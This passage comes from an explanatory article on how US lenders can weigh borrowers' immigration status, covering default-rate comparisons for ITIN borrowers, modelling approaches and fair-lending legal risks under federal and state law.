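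Those lenders hold the records that could test the regulators' claim. A sound test would compare ITIN borrowers with other borrowers who had the same scores and incomes, on loans made before and after enforcement increased. Suppose that a lender found these default rates over the first year of each loan:

| Borrowers | Loans made in 2022 | Loans made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With an ITIN | 5% | 9% |
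| With a Social Security number, same scores | 6% | 7% |

Defaults rose by four points among ITIN borrowers and one point among others, so something specific to ITIN borrowers would account for about three points of the rise. The regulators would have been right that the risk had gone up, but the invented lender would still expect to earn $37 on each ITIN loan, down from $65. Refusing these borrowers would be a mistake for this lender, though a lender with a break-even risk of 8% would now be right to stop lending to them or raise its price.

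The comparison is valid only if the lender chose its ITIN borrowers the same way in both years. If it became stricter in 2025 and accepted only people with long employment, the rise would look smaller than it was. Loans made since the June and July guidance will be especially hard to interpret for this reason. Banks that respond to the guidance by refusing ITIN applicants will have no such loans to compare.

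### Putting status into a model

The simplest approach is to add immigration status to the model's variables and let past loans determine its weight. Regulation B permits this, but the result may not be very useful, because most lenders have few loans to people with each status, and those loans mostly date from before 2025. The model might well show that status makes no difference to risk, or that temporary residents are slightly safer than average, and a bank examiner could reply that past loans are no longer a good guide.

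A lender can instead keep immigration status out of the default-risk model and adjust for it separately, as in the table of three applicants. The model estimates the risk that an applicant defaults while their income lasts, and staff estimate the chance that the income will end because of immigration law. The lender can write down its assumption, for example that 5% of a certain kind of permit are not renewed, and correct it when better figures arrive. An applicant can also challenge the assumption with facts, such as a pending green card application. This fits the advice of Ballard Spahr's lawyers, who recommend that lenders assess applicants individually under written policies, have immigration lawyers help write those policies, and check the results regularly.

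Either method is safer than a fixed refusal rule, but the law differs by type of loan and claim. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| What the lender does | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the CFPB reads it | Fair Housing Act, for home loans | Section 1981 | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone without a green card | Allowed, unless a cover for discrimination by national origin | Open to a disparate impact claim | Courts have let such claims proceed | Unlawful in some states |
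| Counts remaining work authorisation as one factor | Allowed | Open to a claim, but easier to defend | Unsettled | Varies |
| Counts length of American credit history | Allowed | Open to a claim, but easier to defend | No claim without intentional discrimination | Open to a disparate impact claim in some states |

The first row shows why lending only to citizens and green card holders is a bad way to comply with the new guidance. Ballard Spahr's lawyers concluded that such a policy is not safe, because of Section 1981 and because states including California, New York and Washington forbid discrimination by citizenship or immigration status. The last row shows where the effects test mattered most to immigrants. Errors in their scores come from credit history, which lenders use without intending any harm. On the CFPB's reading, no federal claim now covers this unintended harm outside home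 loans.

### The risk of using status

The lawyers also warn that applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long enough for a future administration to take a different view of today's policies. Lenders that rely on Regulation B itself face less risk, because the act protects a lender from liability for anything it does in good faith in conformity with a CFPB rule or interpretation. A lender that stopped testing for disparate impact because of the April rule would have a strong defence under that act, even if a court later disagreed with the CFPB.

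That defence does not extend to Section 1981, the Fair Housing Act or state law. It is also unclear whether a lender could rely on the June statement in the same way, because that statement is non-binding. When the CFPB withdrew the 2023 statement, it argued that a non-binding statement of that kind was not a rule or interpretation and had never protected anyone.

A lender that uses immigration status also creates evidence against itself. The 2026 changes kept the rule that lenders must tell rejected applicants why. If status was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender has to include it in the letter, which the applicant can take to a lawyer. The lender can defend an individual judgment more easily than a blanket rule if its file shows what else it considered and why the remaining risk was too high.

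### The risk of ignoring it

A lender's risk from ignoring immigration status depends first on the type of credit it offers. The June statement covers mortgages and credit cards. A card issuer must check what the customer can afford now, but it generally does not have to predict how long a job will last unless it has specific information about a change. A mortgage lender must consider whether employment income is likely to continue, so it has more reason to notice that a work permit will expire. For car, student and personal loans, the pressure to consider status comes from guidance that bank supervisors issued in July and August, which does not apply to lenders they don't supervise.

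The duty also depends on what the lender knows from the application and other records. A card issuer that never asks about immigration status is therefore less at fault than one that asks, receives a troubling reply and does nothing. A mortgage lender is less able to avoid knowing, since the documents that prove an applicant's income may also show when a work permit expires.

An engineer on a work visa might apply for a 30-year mortgage with 14 months left on her permit. The CFPB requires the lender to consider the expiry date in its records, but not to refuse her because of it. The lender can ask whether her employer is sponsoring her for a green card, how often people in her position get renewals, and how many months of payments her savings would cover. Few applicants can show that they will have the same job in 30 years, and lenders do not refuse citizens on that ground. If she had written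 on the form that she was moving back to Bangalore next year and would earn much less, the lender would have to consider a known change in income, as it would for a citizen about to retire.

The same reasoning is a reason not to investigate every non-citizen. The CFPB's statement is about income from work that requires living in the United States. It gives no reason to rate an applicant lower if she can repay from savings, or from a salary from abroad that would continue wherever she lived.
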